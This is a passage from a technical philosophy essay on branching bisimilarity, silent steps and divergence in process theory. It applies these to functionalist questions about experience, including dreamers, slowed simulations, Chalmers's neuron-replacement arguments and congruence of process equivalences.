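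| Law | Weak | Delay | η | Branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First τ-law: aτx = ax | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Second τ-law, inside a choice: τx + y = τx + x + y | yes | yes | no | no |
| Third τ-law: a(τx + y) = a(τx + y) + ax | yes | no | yes | no |
| Branching law: a(τ(x + y) + x) = a(x + y) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In the branching law, the silent step leads from a state with the options in x to one with the options in both x and y. The first state could already reach the options in y silently, so the step changes nothing.

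### The complaint about branching structure

Van Glabbeek and Weijland object that weak bisimilarity does not respect the branching structure of processes, the points at which a process gains or loses options. In V, every run that ends with coffee passes through a state where the coin is in and tea is still available, but W has a run that never does. Weak bisimilarity does not capture this difference because it puts no condition on the states a system passes through while matching a move.

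When Hennessy and Milner introduced the first version of observation equivalence, they wrote that a satisfactory comparison of programs "must take into account their intermediate states". Weak bisimilarity partly does this, since every state that one system can reach must have an equivalent state in the other. But it doesn't require the equivalent states to appear in the same order along matching runs.

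The difference between V and W matters for some ordinary statements about what will happen. Once the coin is in, V is certain to offer tea at some point, even if only briefly, but W might never offer it. Graf and Sifakis showed that any logic with an operator for "eventually" either separates some weakly bisimilar processes or fails to separate some that are not weakly bisimilar.

An observer with the lamps of the readiness machine can detect a similar difference. The processes a+τb and a+τb+b are weakly bisimilar, but the second can also tap without taking the silent step first. If a lamp is lit whenever tapping is available, an observer of a+τb+b may see the lamp lit and then hear a hum. This can never happen with a+τb, which cannot tap until it has lost the ability to hum.

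Weak bisimilarity can also be lost when we split an action into stages. Suppose we split the coin action into a₁, when the coin enters the slot, and a₂, when it drops. After a₁, W may already be committed to coffee, while V still has to pass through the state that offers tea, so the machines are no longer weakly bisimilar. Van Glabbeek and Weijland prove that branching bisimilarity, in the version preserved inside choices, still holds after such splitting for systems that do one thing at a time. This gives realists about experience a reason to prefer branching bisimilarity, because they do not want the answer to depend on how finely we describe an action.

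The choice between the two relations makes no difference, however, if at least one of the systems has no silent steps. Suppose s is a state of a system without silent steps and is weakly bisimilar to t, a state of another system. Whenever the second system takes a silent step from t, the first has to match it by staying in s, so every state the second system passes through before its next visible action is still equivalent to s. The same reasoning covers the silent steps after the action. The relation therefore meets the extra requirements of branching bisimilarity. Engineers usually check a program against a specification with no silent steps, and van Glabbeek and Weijland knew of no verified protocol for which the choice mattered. The choice can matter when we compare two brains, or a brain and a computer, since both systems have internal activity.

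### The stuttering lemma

The definition of branching bisimilarity mentions only the states at the ends of each run of silent steps. By the stuttering lemma, if a run of silent steps begins and ends in states that are branching bisimilar to a state t, then every state along the run is also branching bisimilar to t.

To see why, let the run go from r through q to r′, where r and r′ are both equivalent to t. Then t can match anything q can do, because r can reach q silently and t is equivalent to r. And q can match anything t can do, because q can reach r′ silently and r′ is equivalent to t. The full proof also has to check the intermediate states. It adds the pair (q, t) to the largest relation of a slightly more permissive kind and shows that the result is still of that kind, so the pair must already have been in the relation.

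The lemma implies that when one system matches another's move, all the states it passes through before the visible action are equivalent. *Branching Place Bisimilarity* (2023) explains this for a similar relation on Petri nets, another model of concurrent systems. A system can't gain or lose an option along the way and still match the move, so branching bisimilarity respects the timing of choices.

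We can also define branching bisimilarity by colouring the states of both systems. We describe each run by listing its colours and actions in order, leaving out silent steps that don't change the colour. The colouring is consistent if any two states of the same colour have the same set of descriptions. Two states are branching bisimilar exactly when some consistent colouring gives them the same colour. Van Glabbeek and Weijland call a silent step between states of the same colour inert. The step from τa to a is inert, but the step from a+τb to b is not.

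### Deleting a computation

If a state's only move is a silent step, that step is always inert. Suppose that s can do nothing except take a silent step to s′. Let R relate every state to itself, and also s and s′ to each other. Only the pair of s and s′ needs checking:

1. When s moves to s′, s′ matches the move by staying where it is, since R relates s′ to itself.
2. When s′ does α and becomes u, s first takes its silent step to s′ and then does α, also becoming u. The state just before α is s′ and the state just after it is u, and R relates each of them to itself.

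R is therefore a branching bisimulation, and s and s′ are branching bisimilar.

Now take a deterministic machine that accepts no input and gives no output while it is computing, so its only move during a computation is the next silent step. Suppose for now that every computation ends, and let end(s) be the state in which the run of silent steps from s finishes. If s is not computing, end(s) is s. We can delete all the computing states and redirect each visible arrow s —a→ t to end(t). The new machine is branching bisimilar to the old one, because relating every old state s to end(s) gives a branching bisimulation between them.

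Suppose the prime-tester now works silently. It receives a number, tries one possible divisor at each step and then outputs "zero". Every state between the input and the output is branching bisimilar to the last one, just before the output. The machine is therefore branching bisimilar to a device that receives a number and outputs "zero" without calculating anything.

Park's theorem also carries over to machines of this kind. Deleting their silent steps leaves deterministic machines, so if two of them have the same visible traces, their reduced versions are bisimilar and the originals are branching bisimilar. A functionalist who replaces weak with branching bisimilarity therefore gains no new way to distinguish these machines from others with the same dispositions. Whether the deleted steps could matter to experience is a separate question.

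### Computations that an input can interrupt

The result changes if the machine accepts an input while it is computing. Suppose the silent prime-tester has a button that stops the calculation and displays how many divisors the machine has tried. Each computing state then has two moves, the next silent step and the response to the button. A machine that has tried three divisors can display "three" if someone presses the button, but one that has tried four cannot. These states are therefore not even weakly bisimilar. None of the silent steps between them is inert, so we can't delete any of them, even though nobody can see them.

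Not every button has this effect. Van Glabbeek and Weijland point out that a silent step from s to s′ is inert whenever s′ can make every other move that s can, reaching the same state each time. (In the version preserved inside choices, s must also not be the start state.) If the button just switches the machine off and works at every stage, including after the calculation, all the silent steps are still inert. If the button stops working when the calculation ends, the last silent step removes an option, as in a+τb, and we can delete every silent step except that one. An interruption therefore prevents us from deleting a silent step only if it matters whether the interruption comes before or after that step.

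Interruptions also show a limit of Park's theorem. The creatures a+τb and a+b have the same visible traces, and each has at most one next state for each state and label, but they are not weakly bisimilar. The theorem still holds if traces include τ, but not if they omit it and a silent step can compete with a visible action. A behaviourist who compares only visible traces will miss the difference. One who also counts refusals can detect it, because a+τb may refuse to hum at the start and a+b never does.

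### Divergence

A state is divergent if it can take silent steps forever. Let d be a process whose only move is a silent step back to itself, and let 0 be a process that has stopped. The relation that pairs d with 0 is a branching bisimulation, because 0 can match d's silent step by staying where it is, and 0 has no moves for d to match. So branching bisimilarity, and therefore weak bisimilarity, equates a process that runs silently forever with one that does nothing. Computer scientists call d's condition livelock, to distinguish it from deadlock.

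Engineers often want to ignore divergence. A program that keeps resending a message until it gets through could in theory resend it forever, but it is usually fair to assume that one attempt will succeed. On that assumption, a process that can either loop silently or do a is as good as one that simply does a, and the usual equivalences treat them as the same. This justification doesn't apply to d, which has no way out of its loop. A machine asked for the largest prime number might silently try one candidate after another. The usual branching bisimilarity treats it as equivalent to a machine that receives the question and jams.

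Van Glabbeek, Luttik and Trčka (2008), in *Branching Bisimilarity with Explicit Divergence*, study a finer version that takes such runs into account. Luttik (2020), in *Divergence-Preserving Branching Bisimilarity*, defines it by adding this condition to those for a branching bisimulation:

Suppose s R t and there is an endless silent run s, s₁, s₂, … whose states are all related to t. Then t can take one or more silent steps to a state related to some state on the run.

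The condition separates d from 0 because every state in the run d, d, d, … is related to 0, but 0 can't take any silent steps.

Luttik shows that it is too weak to require only that divergent states be related to divergent states. Suppose two creatures can answer a question, but can instead take a silent step into an endless trance in which they can't respond to anything. Only the first can also ponder silently for ever while remaining ready to answer. Both are divergent at the start because both can enter the trance, so the weaker condition doesn't distinguish them. Luttik's condition does, because the first creature's endless pondering stays in a state related to the second creature's starting state, while the second creature's only silent step takes it into the trance.

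De Nicola and Vaandrager's divergence-*sensitive* branching bisimilarity treats a stopped process as if it were divergent, so it still equates d with 0. The similarly named divergence-*preserving* branching bisimilarity, also called branching bisimilarity with explicit divergence, separates them. According to Luttik, it is the coarsest equivalence that separates livelock from deadlock, still holds when systems run in parallel, and preserves the truth of every formula of a rich temporal logic. The logic can express that something will eventually happen, but it has no operator for "at the next step", which would make silent steps detectable.

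Preserving divergence does not prevent finite computations from being deleted. If a state's only move is a silent step, the state and its successor are equivalent even under the divergence-preserving version, because either both can run silently forever or neither can. An endless computation can't be deleted entirely, but it can be reduced to fewer states. For example, the search for the largest prime passes through infinitely many different states, but if nothing can interrupt it, it is equivalent to d, which has only one state.

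### The second spectrum

Van Glabbeek's second survey of process equivalences, *The Linear Time–Branching Time Spectrum II* (1993), covers systems with silent steps. Weak trace equivalence, which compares only the sequences of visible actions, is at the coarse end of the spectrum. Van Glabbeek and colleagues note that branching bisimilarity with explicit divergence is at the fine end. Weak, delay and η-bisimilarity lie in between, along with versions of failures equivalence and of other relations from the first survey.

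Many relations in the first survey have several counterparts here, because there is more than one way to ignore silent steps and to treat divergence. One can ignore divergence, preserve it, or treat a divergent process as incompletely described. Van Glabbeek and Weijland note that the third approach distinguishes some processes that the first does not, and vice versa, so neither is finer than the other.

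The choice of equivalence can make a large difference in practice. Van Glabbeek and Weijland compare the smallest systems equivalent to Peterson's protocol for sharing a resource under different relations. The smallest system has 17 states under branching bisimilarity and 14 under weak bisimilarity. It has 9 under coupled simulation, a slightly coarser relation that can also ignore some differences in when a system silently makes its choices, and 4 under failures equivalence.

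## Whether silent steps can matter to experience

An engineer can often delete everything a machine does between an input and an output, and the result will still be branching bisimilar to the original. If branching bisimilar machines have the same experiences, these deletions never change what the machine experiences. Functionalists have a good reason to want a principle like this, because it allows for different hardware. But its consequences for silent calculation and dreams are very hard to accept.

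### The argument from clock cycles

Suppose a model of a brain advances one millisecond at a time, and a computer takes thousands of clock cycles to work out each step. If the interface records only completed steps, the cycles are silent. Strong bisimilarity still counts them, so it separates this computer from another that takes a few more. One can argue from this that functionalists should ignore silent steps altogether:

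1. Strong bisimilarity separates two deterministic machines if one takes more silent steps than the other between the same visible actions.
2. Machines with different hardware almost always differ in this way.
3. Different hardware can have the same functional organization, and so the same experience.
4. Sameness of functional organization must therefore ignore some silent steps.
5. Silent steps are all equally invisible, so if it ignores some of them, it should ignore them all.

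The first claim follows from the definition. The second is true of real machines, since even a new compiler changes the number of cycles, although one could build two different machines whose cycles match exactly. The third is functionalism. Godfrey-Smith (2023) criticises functionalists for neglecting time in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, and uses Microsoft Word as an example of how they think. The program runs faster on one machine than on another, "but it does run on both".

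The fourth claim follows from the first three, but it doesn't refute the principle that experience is invariant under strong bisimilarity. The principle doesn't apply to the slower computer, so it is consistent with that computer having the experience. A functionalist could accept the principle and still find it nearly useless, because it covers so few of the machines that functionalists care about.

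The fifth claim is the weak one. Take the counter, whose lamp flashes when its cells x and y both hold 0. Each step reverses y and sets x to 1 if the old values differ and to 0 otherwise. A computer that can write to only one cell at a time needs three cycles for this, and a spare cell t. Here it goes from 01 to 10:

| Cycle | x | y | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0 | 1 | empty |
| 1: store the new value of x in t | 0 | 1 | 1 |
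| 2: reverse y | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3: copy t into x | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After the second cycle, both cells hold 0, which never happens between 01 and 10 in the original counter. If the lamp read the cells continuously, it would flash at the wrong moment, so the designer has to keep it disconnected until the third cycle. An experimenter could also reveal the difference by changing x after the first cycle. In the original counter, a change to x affects the next step, but here the third cycle overwrites it.

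We can ignore the extra cycles because together they carry out one step of the counter, and the interface doesn't include what happens within that step. This is a better reason than that the cycles are invisible, and it doesn't apply to every silent step. A functionalist can therefore accept the fourth claim and reject the fifth.

### Silent arithmetic

If we ignore every silent step, we can lose the distinction between Chalmers's prime-tester and the plain device that outputs zero without calculating. When the prime-tester works silently and nothing can interrupt it, the two machines are branching bisimilar, so the principle implies that they have the same experience.

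It also implies something about the prime-tester on its own. Given 7, the machine divides by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 before it answers. Let s₀, s₁, …, s₅ be its states from the moment it has received 7 to the moment it is ready to answer. Each silent step between them is inert, so these states are all branching bisimilar to each other, and

E(s₀) = E(s₁) = … = E(s₅).

In general, experience cannot change during a run of inert silent steps. This may not trouble anyone in the case of the prime-tester, which probably has no experience. But suppose two people, Fay and Gus, say "zero" whenever they hear a number. Gus says it without thinking. Fay first checks in her head whether the number is prime. Given 91, she tries 2, 3 and 5, gets bored, and is pleased to find that 7 divides it, so her experience obviously changes while she is silent.

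Fay is not yet a counterexample, because we could interrupt her. If we asked what she was doing, she might say "trying 5", so her silent steps are not inert. Suppose instead that she can neither hear nor speak while she calculates, and that she forgets the whole calculation before she answers. Her silent steps are then inert, because nothing outside her will ever depend on how far she has got. The principle implies that her experience stays exactly the same throughout the calculation, and that she feels exactly what Gus feels.

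Yet the calculation is the same as before. We have only cut off its possible effects on the outside world, and it is hard to believe that this would freeze Fay's experience. Someone who thinks that experience consists in being able to report it could accept the result. Most functionalists would instead say that Fay's thoughts still affect her attention, her mood and her next thought. An interface that records only what she hears and says leaves out these internal effects.

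### The isolated dreamer

A dreamer with no inputs or outputs is a more extreme case, because every step is silent. The usual form of branching bisimilarity ignores divergence, the ability to take silent steps forever, so it equates the dreamer with a system that has stopped. By this standard, the dreamer has no experience if a stopped system has none.

The version that preserves divergence seems to be an obvious remedy, but it helps only if the dream never ends:

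| Isolated dreamer | If we ignore divergence | If we preserve divergence |
|---|---|---|
| dreams for ever | equivalent to a stopped system | equivalent to any other endless silent process |
| dreams for an hour, then dies | equivalent to a stopped system | equivalent to a stopped system |

An endless dream now differs from death, but an endless nightmare is equivalent to an endless pleasant dream, and both are equivalent to an endless search for the largest prime number. If the dreamer dies after an hour, the dream has only finitely many silent steps, and we can still delete them all, which makes it equivalent to death. Whether a dreamer feels anything tonight would therefore depend on whether the dream will ever end.

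One could reply that real dreamers are never completely isolated, because someone could wake them. Suppose an alarm can ring at any time, and compare three sleepers:

- Hal wakes and describes the dream he was having.
- Ida wakes with no memory of her dream and says "good morning".
- Jon was not dreaming. He also wakes and says "good morning".

The alarm distinguishes all three from a dead person, who does nothing when it rings. It also distinguishes the stages of Hal's dream, since he might describe a lion if woken at one stage and a train if woken at another. But it leaves Ida equivalent to Jon, because it takes her to the same waking state at every stage of her dream, so her silent steps are inert. The reply therefore works only for dreams that a sleeper could report on waking. It also requires waking to have some visible result. If the sleeper could hear the alarm but never respond, all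 the states would accept the same input and show nothing, so they would be equivalent.

It is also odd that an alarm that never rings should make a difference to a dream. Chalmers relies on a similar idea when he suggests moving the boundary inwards for someone who is blind, deaf and paralysed. The person's sensitivity to stimulation that never comes shows that a cognitive system is present, whereas a system with only one possible sequence of states would be "a wind-up toy". But sensitivity could be a sign of the right mechanisms without being what experience consists in. Cutting the wire to the alarm leaves the mechanisms that produce the dream in place.

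Chalmers mentions a general form of this problem, raised by Tim Maudlin. Could blocking a connection in a currently inactive part of a system change or remove the system's experience? Maudlin thinks not, and argues that computation therefore cannot be the basis of the mind. A functionalist cannot simply agree that unused connections never matter, because a system's computational organization includes what it would do in other circumstances.

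Kanai and Ma propose a compromise in which what a system would do under other conditions counts only if the part that would do it is also active in producing the system's present state. On this view, the alarm is irrelevant while it is silent, but the neurons that produce the dream matter, and so does how they would respond to an intervention. This gives the right answer for both Ida and Fay. However, many neurons are inactive at any given moment, and it is far from obvious that none of them affects experience. A brain in which a certain neuron is quiet may represent something that the same brain without that neuron does not.

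### Two kinds of silent step

The clock cycles seemed irrelevant because they only implement a step of the organization we care about, while Fay's thoughts seem relevant because they are steps of that organization. We can state this difference exactly using the function f, which maps physical states to the states of an abstract automaton. A silent step from s to s′ is part of the implementation if f(s) = f(s′), and a functional transition otherwise.

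In the computer that imitates the counter, f must depend on the cycle as well as the cells. It maps the state after the second cycle to 01, even though both cells hold 0, because the step is not yet complete. The first two cycles are then part of the implementation, and the third makes the transition to 10.

Once we know f, we can make branching bisimilarity suit a functionalist by giving every functional transition a visible label and leaving the rest silent. If we label the prime-tester's move from one divisor to the next, branching bisimilarity no longer equates the prime-tester with the plain device, but it still ignores the hundreds of cycles that a single division might take. So the examples of Fay and the dreamer are objections to ignoring silent steps at an outer interface, and a functionalist can still use branching bisimilarity at a richer one.

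But the distinction depends on f, and so on the automaton we chose. The same divisions in the prime-tester are part of the implementation if we describe it as a one-state machine that outputs zero, but functional transitions if we describe it as a set of registers.

Some choices of f fail for reasons unrelated to consciousness. For example, they may violate closure, Kanai and Ma's condition that the current group of physical states, together with the input and any intervention, must determine the next group. Suppose we group the computer's states by x and y alone and observe them after every cycle. This grouping is not closed, because 00 at the start of a step leads to 00 again, while 00 in the middle of a step can lead to 10. It is closed if we observe the states only after every third cycle. We can therefore use closure to discover that three cycles belong together, even if we don't know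 that the computer is imitating a counter.

Closure doesn't determine which closed grouping matters, though. The full list of x, y, t and the current cycle is also closed, and so is the grouping that puts every state into one class. Kanai and Ma leave the choice open but mention integrated information and effective information as possible ways to make it. The exclusion postulate of integrated information theory would settle the choice in both time and space. If the postulate is true, we can find the right grouping without knowing the relevant organization in advance, but accepting it means accepting a theory of which organization matters.

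Miłkowski (2011), in *Beyond Formal Structure*, adds the constraint that we must be able to identify the parts of a computing mechanism at a lower level, independently of their role in the computation. This excludes arbitrary groupings, but which variables belong in the description still depends on the capacity we want to explain. The prime-tester's capacity is testing for primes, so the divisions count. Nobody has an equally clear description of the capacity that would explain experience. So we can rule out some ways of drawing the distinction in advance, but to complete it we need a view about which organization matters.

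### Timing in implementation

The silent steps in these examples all take time. The equivalences ignore this time, but Miłkowski argues that a theory of implementation cannot. The standard definition of a Turing machine specifies what happens at each step but not how long the step takes. Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata also omit durations, and Miłkowski thinks no abstract model designed to describe only the steps of a computation will be enough.

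One of his examples is a Linux laptop that emulates an old Macintosh running WordPerfect. The laptop goes through the old machine's steps, but it also has an emulator that can break. So two systems can carry out the same computation and still differ in causal structure and in how they can fail.

Psychologists also use timing to find out which computation a brain performs. In experiments on mental rotation, people judge whether two pictures show the same object, and take longer the further one picture is turned relative to the other. These delays suggest that people rotate an image in their heads, which their answers alone would not suggest. Miłkowski notes that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon specified timing properties for their model of human problem solving so that they could use reaction times as evidence.

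A stopwatch would also help with the prime-tester. If each division takes a second, the prime-tester, which tries every smaller number from 2 upwards, takes 89 seconds for 91 and 95 seconds for 97, while the plain device answers at once. The two machines are therefore no longer equivalent if the interface records time. But a timer that waits n − 2 seconds when given the number n would match the prime-tester without doing any division.

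If the prime-tester stops at the first divisor it finds, it reaches 7 when testing 91 and takes only 6 seconds. Its delays now reveal the smallest divisor of every number that is not prime. Any machine that matches these delays must have that information, whether it calculates it or looks it up in a table. So including timing in the interface can make silent work visible, but how much it reveals depends on the details of the work.

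Miłkowski's argument is about explaining cognition and does not show that speed affects experience. A functionalist can use reaction times to discover a brain's organization and still hold that a slower system with that organization has the same experience. Someone who rejects this needs a reason to think that timing is part of the organization.

Godfrey-Smith offers such a reason. He thinks how long brain processes take and whether they occur together are functional properties of a brain. He also suggests that experience depends on large-scale electrical rhythms as well as on signals between individual cells. He describes an experiment in which Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed fruit flies two objects that flickered at different rates. Flies usually attend to the larger object. When the researchers activated a reward circuit to make the smaller one more attractive, the flies were more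 likely to attend to it, and a faster rhythm in their brains became locked in time to its flicker. Earlier work had found that a rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles a second was much weaker when flies were in a sleep-like state.

This is evidence that relative timing matters to attention, and perhaps to experience, but it is much weaker evidence about absolute speed. If we slowed a fly and its surroundings a thousandfold, each cycle of a 25-hertz rhythm would take 40 seconds, but the rhythm would still be locked to the flicker. Godfrey-Smith also reports that Block asks why the flicker of electric lights has no obvious effect on our experience if these rhythms matter so much. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and doesn't answer it.

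Godfrey-Smith holds that similarity in timing is a matter of degree, so it makes no sense to ask how exact the timing of a "perfect" duplicate must be. This is a problem for any invariance principle that includes time. No two brains will ever match if the principle requires exact timing, but if it tolerates differences of up to a millisecond, matching is not transitive. In a chain of a thousand and one systems, each a millisecond slower to respond than the one before, every neighbouring pair would match, so the first and last would have to have the same experience even though they are a second apart. Godfrey-Smith avoids this by accepting that an extra millisecond also makes a tiny difference to experience. That seems right, but it means replacing the equivalence with a measure of similarity.

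### Slowed simulations

A machine with a million silent steps added before each visible action is branching bisimilar to the original, provided that nothing can interrupt the new steps. The equivalence therefore allows any amount of slowing. *The hard problem and the measurement problem* (2020) includes this as a lemma: a computer running a closed simulation that contains conscious agents "can be arbitrarily slow". It argues that nobody inside could detect the slowing, and concludes that a simple Turing machine could run the simulation and produce the same experiences as a supercomputer.

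This works only if the simulation is closed, because a slowed person who had to catch a real ball would miss it. Even then, if nobody inside can detect a difference, that is a weak reason to think there is none. Kanai and Ma point out that two systems can be indistinguishable from the inside without this alone implying that they have the same experience, and that the intuition is useful only when it reflects a shared structure. Their definition pairs up states, inputs, interventions and readouts, but not times. A computer that takes a thousand cycles per step can satisfy it only if we count the thousand cycles as one step. They also allow that if temporal continuity matters to consciousness, it belongs in the structure that a simulation must preserve.

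The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, thinks that the time between steps does matter to experience. In an algorithm, he says, a microsecond or a million years could pass between two steps without changing the computation. A living brain can't wait like this, because it must constantly work against its own decay. He adds that experience itself seems to flow continuously. The brain's constant work against decay shows that it depends on time in a way that algorithms do not, but leaves open whether experience does. The apparent flow of experience doesn't settle the question either, because an experience *of* continuous change might come from a process with separate steps, just as an experience of something large need not come from a large part of the brain.

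*What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2014) takes a position between these views. It suggests that a simulation could preserve the logical structure of an experience while its physical "texture" changed, and that a very different architecture might alter the timing of events relative to one another and so affect the simulated brain's state. Such a change in timing seems most likely when a computer updates neurons one at a time, because events that happen together in the brain then happen together only in simulated time. Slowing a whole brain evenly would not have this effect.

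A very slow simulation might also consist mostly of pauses. Solé (2007), in *Consciousness, brains and the replica problem*, uses a thought experiment to argue that even a temporary shutdown of brain activity irreversibly ends the conscious experience. If that is true of every pause, no experience could continue from one step to the next in a simulation that stops completely between steps. But his argument is about whether the same consciousness returns. An invariance principle concerns only what the restarted system's experience is like, and that experience could be exactly like the old one even if it belonged to someone new. Kanai and Ma likewise hold that pausing raises a question about continuity but doesn't show that the simulation lacks the relevant organization.

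Slowing may change how much experience there is, even if it leaves every momentary experience the same. In *Slowing down pleasures and pains, once again*, Pruss (2020) imagines playing the computer game Asteroids while the game and his brain slow down together. He thinks he would notice nothing and the pleasure would have the same total value, although it would take longer. Yet ten minutes of steady pleasure seem worth about twice as much as five, and slowing a person's whole life to half speed would make five minutes of pleasure last ten.

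The natural reply is that how bad a pain is depends on its felt duration rather than its clock time, and that slowing a simulation does not change felt duration. Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, grants that this is intuitive but argues that no known account of felt duration makes it plausible. If he is right, a functionalist cannot assume that an hour of pain in a slowed simulation is no worse than the same pain lasting a few seconds at normal speed.

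The invariance principle doesn't settle whether silent steps matter to experience, because E(x) is the experience of a system in its current state. The principle can show that a slowed system goes through the same experiences in the same order, but not how long each one lasts or whether the length matters. If a system is in constant pain and takes only inert silent steps, its states after a second and after an hour are equivalent. If the later state includes a feeling that the pain has gone on for a long time, and the system could report this, then the steps between them were not inert. But if the hour has no such effect, the equivalence doesn't distinguish it from a single moment, and a functionalist who thinks the hour is worse has to include duration in the description of the system.

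## What the neuron-replacement argument requires of an equivalence

Chalmers's two main arguments for organizational invariance replace a brain's neurons with silicon chips a little at a time, and assume that each swap leaves the brain's organization unchanged. But a chip that does a neuron's job will almost certainly take a different number of internal steps to do it. The arguments therefore need an equivalence that still holds after parts are replaced, but not all process equivalences do.

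### Fading qualia

The first argument is meant to show that a functional copy of a conscious person would not lack experience. Chalmers argues by reductio:

1. Suppose that nature allows absent qualia. Then there could be a Robot that has a conscious person's functional organization, with chips instead of neurons, and no experience.
2. We can get from the person to Robot by replacing neurons with chips, a few at a time, without ever changing the functional organization.
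3. Somewhere in this series, experience either vanishes in a single step or fades gradually.
4. It does not vanish in a single step.
5. If it fades, someone in the middle, Joe, has faint experiences but judges that they are vivid.
6. A conscious and rational being is not so thoroughly wrong about its own experience.
7. So nature does not allow absent qualia.

If the fourth premise were false, we could make a whole field of experience disappear and reappear by switching between one neuron and its chip. No known fundamental law has jumps like this. In a nonlinear system, a small change can have a large effect, but the effect still passes through every value in between, so the experience would fade.

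Chalmers illustrates the fifth premise by imagining Joe at a basketball game. Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only pale pink and murky brown. He has only the mildest twinge where the original person has a throbbing headache. People also lose experience gradually when they fall asleep, but their functioning changes too, whereas Joe still functions exactly as the original person does.

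### Dancing qualia

This argument does not rule out inverted qualia. If a person sees red where Robot sees blue, the systems in between could see intermediate colours, and none of them need be wrong about how vivid or varied their experience is. The second argument covers this case:

1. Suppose that a person sees red and a silicon copy with the same functional organization sees blue.
2. Compare the systems with 10 per cent of the brain replaced, 20 per cent, and so on. Ten unnoticeable changes cannot lead from red to blue, so two neighbours in this series have noticeably different experiences.
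3. These neighbours differ only in one circuit, which is at most a tenth of the system. Install the second system's version of the circuit in the first as a backup, with a switch between the two versions.
4. Flipping the switch changes the experience from red to blue. Since the functional organization stays the same, the person judges that nothing has happened.
5. But a rational person who is paying attention can notice a large change in their experience.
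6. So the two systems in the first step do not have different experiences.

Chalmers adds that the molecules in our brains change constantly without affecting what our neurons do. If such changes could alter experience without our noticing, our own experiences of colour might be switching back and forth now.

Chalmers also thinks that someone could in principle perform the experiment, and that the subject's report of a constant red would be strong evidence. But the set-up guarantees that the subject would give the same report even if the colours had danced. The report is therefore not evidence either way, and the argument has to rest on the principle that people can notice large changes.

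### Replacement and congruence

Let C[p] be a brain that contains a part p. The context C is everything else in the brain, and replacing p with a chip q gives C[q]. An equivalence ≈ is a congruence for a class of contexts if, for every context C in the class,

p ≈ q implies C[p] ≈ C[q].

Let x₀, x₁, …, xₙ be the series from the person to Robot. If each replacement exchanges a part for an equivalent one and ≈ is a congruence, then x₀ ≈ x₁, x₁ ≈ x₂ and so on, so x₀ ≈ xₙ by transitivity. If ≈ is not a congruence, any replacement can produce a system that is not equivalent to the previous one, even though the exchanged parts are equivalent.

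Chalmers makes an assumption of this kind when he says that a chip will make no difference to the system's functional organization if it has "the right input/output function". He does not mention congruence, and the computer scientists who study it have programs in mind, so connecting the two is an inference. But van Glabbeek (2010) explains in *The Coarsest Precongruences Respecting Safety and Liveness Properties* that calling two processes equivalent essentially means that one can replace the other "without untoward side effect", and a surgeon who replaces neurons needs a very similar guarantee.

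However, Chalmers's argument applies two standards. The whole systems must match component by component, while a chip and the neuron it replaces need only match in their inputs and outputs. If the neurons are the components, replacing one with a chip whose responses depend on its inputs in the same way preserves the organization by definition. It remains open which of the process equivalences captures having the same input/output function.

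### Equivalent parts in different wholes

Suppose two parts count as equivalent if they have the same completed traces. Then a(b+c) and ab+ac are equivalent. But these are the drinks machines P and Q, and with a customer who insists on tea, only Q can deadlock after the coin. Similarly, a person whose a(b+c) was replaced with ab+ac might stop in the middle of a sentence. Completed trace equivalence is therefore not a congruence, so the second premise of the fading argument fails for it.

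Failures equivalence solves this problem, but it is not a congruence for every kind of context either. For example, a(b+cd)+a(f+ce) and a(b+ce)+a(f+cd) have the same failure pairs. In a context that gives b priority over c, c can't happen when b is available, so c can only lead to e in the first process and to d in the second. The completed traces of the wholes therefore differ. According to van Glabbeek, adding priorities preserves ready trace equivalence, ready simulation and bisimilarity, but not failures equivalence. Since neurons can inhibit one another, a context in which one signal suppresses another is plausible. Contexts with time-outs also fail to preserve failures equivalence, as with the customer who gives up on tea and takes coffee.

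Ignoring silent steps causes a different problem, which the humming and tapping creatures a+b and a+τb illustrated earlier. Although τa is weakly bisimilar to a, τa+c is not weakly bisimilar to a+c, because τa+c can take a silent step that removes the option of c. Bloom, Istrail and Meyer note in *Bisimulation Can't Be Traced* that a bisimulation that ignores silent actions is not a congruence for the choice operation of CCS. Branching bisimilarity fails on the same example. The usual repair requires a system to match an initial silent step with at least one silent step of its own, which separates τa from a.

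This failure affects a replaced neuron only if its internal steps can settle a choice. Weak bisimilarity is still a congruence for parts that run side by side and exchange signals. But if a chip draws so much power while warming up that a neighbouring circuit shuts down, the silent step of warming up determines which circuit can act.

### The coarsest congruences

How fine a congruence must be depends on what contexts can do to a part. Process theorists build contexts from operators, which they define by rules such as "if p can do a and become p′, then the whole can do a and become the whole with p′ in place of p". A format restricts the form of these rules. For each format, the coarsest congruence that preserves completed traces equates two parts exactly when they give the same completed traces in every context that format allows.

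Groote and Vaandrager (1992), in *Structured Operational Semantics and Bisimulation as a Congruence*, compare the results for three classes of contexts. The speakers Ann, Ben, Cara, Dan and Eve, who commit themselves to their answers at different times, show the differences:

| Contexts | Coarsest congruence | Tells apart | Still equates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSP-style operators | failures equivalence | ab+ac and a(b+c) | Ann, abc+abd, and Ben, a(bc+bd) |
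| GSOS format | ready simulation | Ann and Ben | Ben and Cara, abc+a(bc+bd) |
| Pure tyft/tyxt format | 2-nested simulation | Ben and Cara | Dan, abc+a(bc+b), and Eve, a(bc+b) |

CSP-style contexts run a part alongside others and can block its actions. GSOS contexts can also copy the part at any moment, as Unix's "fork" copies a running program. Contexts in the pure tyft/tyxt format can also look ahead and respond now to what the part could do several steps later. The results for GSOS and pure tyft/tyxt contexts are for image-finite systems. If pure tyft/tyxt contexts have to preserve only ordinary traces, which don't record whether a process has stopped, the coarsest congruence is simulation equivalence.

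GSOS rules can also include negative conditions, such as "if p cannot do b". These do not distinguish any additional processes, because copying a part and seeing where the whole stops already reveals the same differences.

None of the three classes leads to bisimilarity. Bloom and colleagues say one could easily get it by adding an operation that signals whenever two processes are not bisimilar. They object that this begs the question, since one could justify any other relation in the same way, even isomorphism. Combining lookahead with negative conditions also leads to bisimilarity for image-finite systems, but only if one restricts the rules to keep them consistent. Groote and Vaandrager repeat an example of unrestricted rules under which a process can move if and only if it cannot.

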